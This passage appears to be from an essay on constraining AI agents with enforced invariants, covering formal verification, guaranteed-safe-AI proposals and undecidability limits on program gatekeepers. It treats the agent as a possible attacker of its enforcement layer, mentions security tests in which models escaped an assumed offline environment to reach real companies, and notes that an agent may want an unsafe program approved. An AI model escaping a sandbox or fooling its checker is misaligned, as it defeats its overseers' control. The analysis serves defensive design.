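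The enforcement software also has to withstand attacks from the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as a possible attacker of that software, whether or not anyone suspects it is malicious. The paper analyzes eleven real attacks on agents, and in all eleven, information went somewhere it shouldn't have. Some of the products had protections such as permission prompts, but these didn't cover every route the information could take.

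### Invariants that people invented

Agents may have more in common with bookkeeping and operating systems than with physics. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records each transaction as equal debits and credits, so total debits always equal total credits. The totals stay equal because every permitted entry preserves the equality, not because a law of nature requires it.

Computers enforce many rules of this kind. The kernel, the core of an operating system, prevents one program from reading another's memory. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, is designed to reject ordinary code that could use memory after giving it up. These protections don't depend on what a program is for or whether its author is honest. An invariant can therefore constrain something complicated and untrusted without a law of nature to enforce it.

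*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this approach to agents. The kernel treats every program as untrusted, and security depends on a small set of trusted parts. For an agent, these would include the policy, the software that checks each request and the barriers that isolate the agent. The paper also explains why the approach fits agents imperfectly. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent receives a new task in ordinary language each time, and the task can change along the way, so someone or something has to keep working out which permissions the agent should have.

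The trusted parts can also contain errors. Linux includes a checker that examines small programs before they run inside the kernel, much as an enforcement layer examines an agent's actions. Claude found more than a hundred flaws in this checker, as Antipov reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026). At least one, present since 2020, could have given a local user powers they shouldn't have. Claude also found several dozen ways in which Rust's compiler accepted programs that broke the language's safety rules. Experts had worked on both tools for years, and a new enforcement layer for agents is unlikely to start with fewer errors for its size.

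The same research shows how much it helps to write an invariant down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, or invariants. Researchers tested several methods on 21 known bugs. In one, Claude Mythos 5 tried to prove informally that the code was correct. According to Antipov, this method found all 21 bugs when the researchers told the model which rule the code broke, but only eight when they didn't. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, found just one, even with checks based on the broken rule.

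### What machine-checked proofs now cover

Formal verification goes further than informal proof because a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. Until recently, the cost ruled it out for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify.

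In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 widely used software libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company. According to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers started from 239 existing fuzz tests and turned the expected result of each into a statement about every possible input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then proved that the program would finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The project took a few weeks, and Claude fixed some bugs it found along the way.

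Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that if a language model invents nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so experts can examine it closely.

The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the tests use, and only programs that do one thing at a time. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. But *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) already presents a proof that covers the whole run of one x86 program under Linux. That proof is about the finished machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of errors.

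These results suggest that verifying an enforcement layer would be practical for developers. The payment tool needs only a few lines of code, far fewer than a typical software library. The harder part would be proving that it follows its budget rule. A payment tool that never crashes could still pay twice, and unlike "does not crash", which means the same thing for every program, the budget rule needs its own specification. The proof would also have to cover simultaneous requests, because parallel agents broke their shared budgets in Khan's tests. The proofs for the 123 libraries didn't deal with parallel programs.

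Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications and models are now the main bottleneck because AI has made proofs easier to produce. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of the company's software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes, some for errors in the timing of parallel operations. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but think it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, likewise welcomes the spread of formal verification but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

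### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs from software to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In their proposal, a powerful AI system would have to come with a proof that it meets requirements set by humans, and hardware would not run code without such a proof.

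Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide a guarantee into three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The payment tool has simple versions of all three. Its world model is a balance and a rule for how payments change it, its specification is the 500-dollar limit, and its verifier is the proof by induction. To guarantee that the office agent's emails never harm anyone, a designer would need a world model that predicts how people react to emails.

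In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that a proof establishes facts about a mathematical model, not about the physical world. Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model accurately, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Even with a guarantee for a physical system, inspectors would have to keep checking that the system still matched the model. Dickson also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles in time.

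Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a world model doesn't have to be perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues allow probabilistic guarantees, and a model can represent uncertainty by allowing for a range of outcomes. A structural engineer can design a bridge for the heaviest load it might have to carry without predicting the path of every truck. This works if the engineer can put a trustworthy upper limit on the load. It is much less clear who could set such a limit on what a capable agent might persuade people to do.

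The proofs for software libraries weaken Dickson's argument about the pace of AI progress. AI now writes proofs that were too expensive when Dickson published. But an accurate world model was available for these proofs, because engineers design processors and operating systems and document how they should behave. No such documentation exists for customers, markets or hospitals.

The security tests at Anthropic show how a guarantee can fail even when only computer systems are involved. Suppose someone had proved that no action inside the test environment could affect an outside system, assuming the environment had no internet connection. The proof could have been correct, and the models would still have reached real companies. A more advanced verifier wouldn't have helped, because the error was in the world model, which included the false assumption that there was no connection.

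### What no checker can decide

Another objection comes from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property. "Never sends customer data to an outsider" is one example.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) illustrates the difficulty by imagining a gatekeeper that must decide whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. The only rule is that a program must never open a safe. Suppose the gatekeeper always decides correctly. For any calculation, someone could write a program that performs it and then opens the safe if it ends. The gatekeeper would have to reject this program if the calculation ends and approve it if the calculation runs forever,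 so its decision would reveal whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation, so no such gatekeeper can exist.

One program in the paper looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two prime numbers, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture and is still unproved. Running the program for a million steps reveals no violation, but that doesn't show whether one will happen later.

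Pérez-Acle also shows that any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones. Consider a program that runs a copy of the gatekeeper's test on itself and opens the safe if and only if the test approves it. If the gatekeeper approved this program, it would open the safe, so a reliable gatekeeper can never approve it. The program therefore never opens the safe, which makes it a harmless program that the gatekeeper fails to approve.

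A time limit removes the impossibility, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, no reliable method is much faster than running them. Similarly, if developers limit the length of a language model's responses, every response ends, so in principle they could check every prompt. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to check in practice.

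These theorems concern the worst case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle came from specially constructed programs rather than typical ones. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so if an agent wrote the program and has a reason to get it approved.

An enforcement layer that acts while a program runs avoids much of the problem. It doesn't have to predict whether the program will ever try to open the safe, because it can block the attempt when it happens. This doesn't help with requirements that no monitor can enforce, such as eventually answering every customer.

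Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can judge every possible AI system. They argue that developers can do without one by building systems only from combinations of a limited set of operations they have proved safe. They also require that the system always stop after a finite number of steps. Pérez-Acle comes to a compatible conclusion that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, rather than a correct decision about every program.

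The reply works only if combining safe parts produces a safe whole, and this needs its own proof. The two payments in Sterling's example, like the agents that CaMeL protected separately, were each safe alone but not together. In both cases, the designers had to extend the guarantee to how the parts interacted.

Developers could build a payment tool or an enforcement layer from parts proven correct, but they don't build language models that way. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and the operations that use them are mostly multiplications and additions. No single multiplication or addition is safe or unsafe, so proving each one correct wouldn't show how the model will behave.
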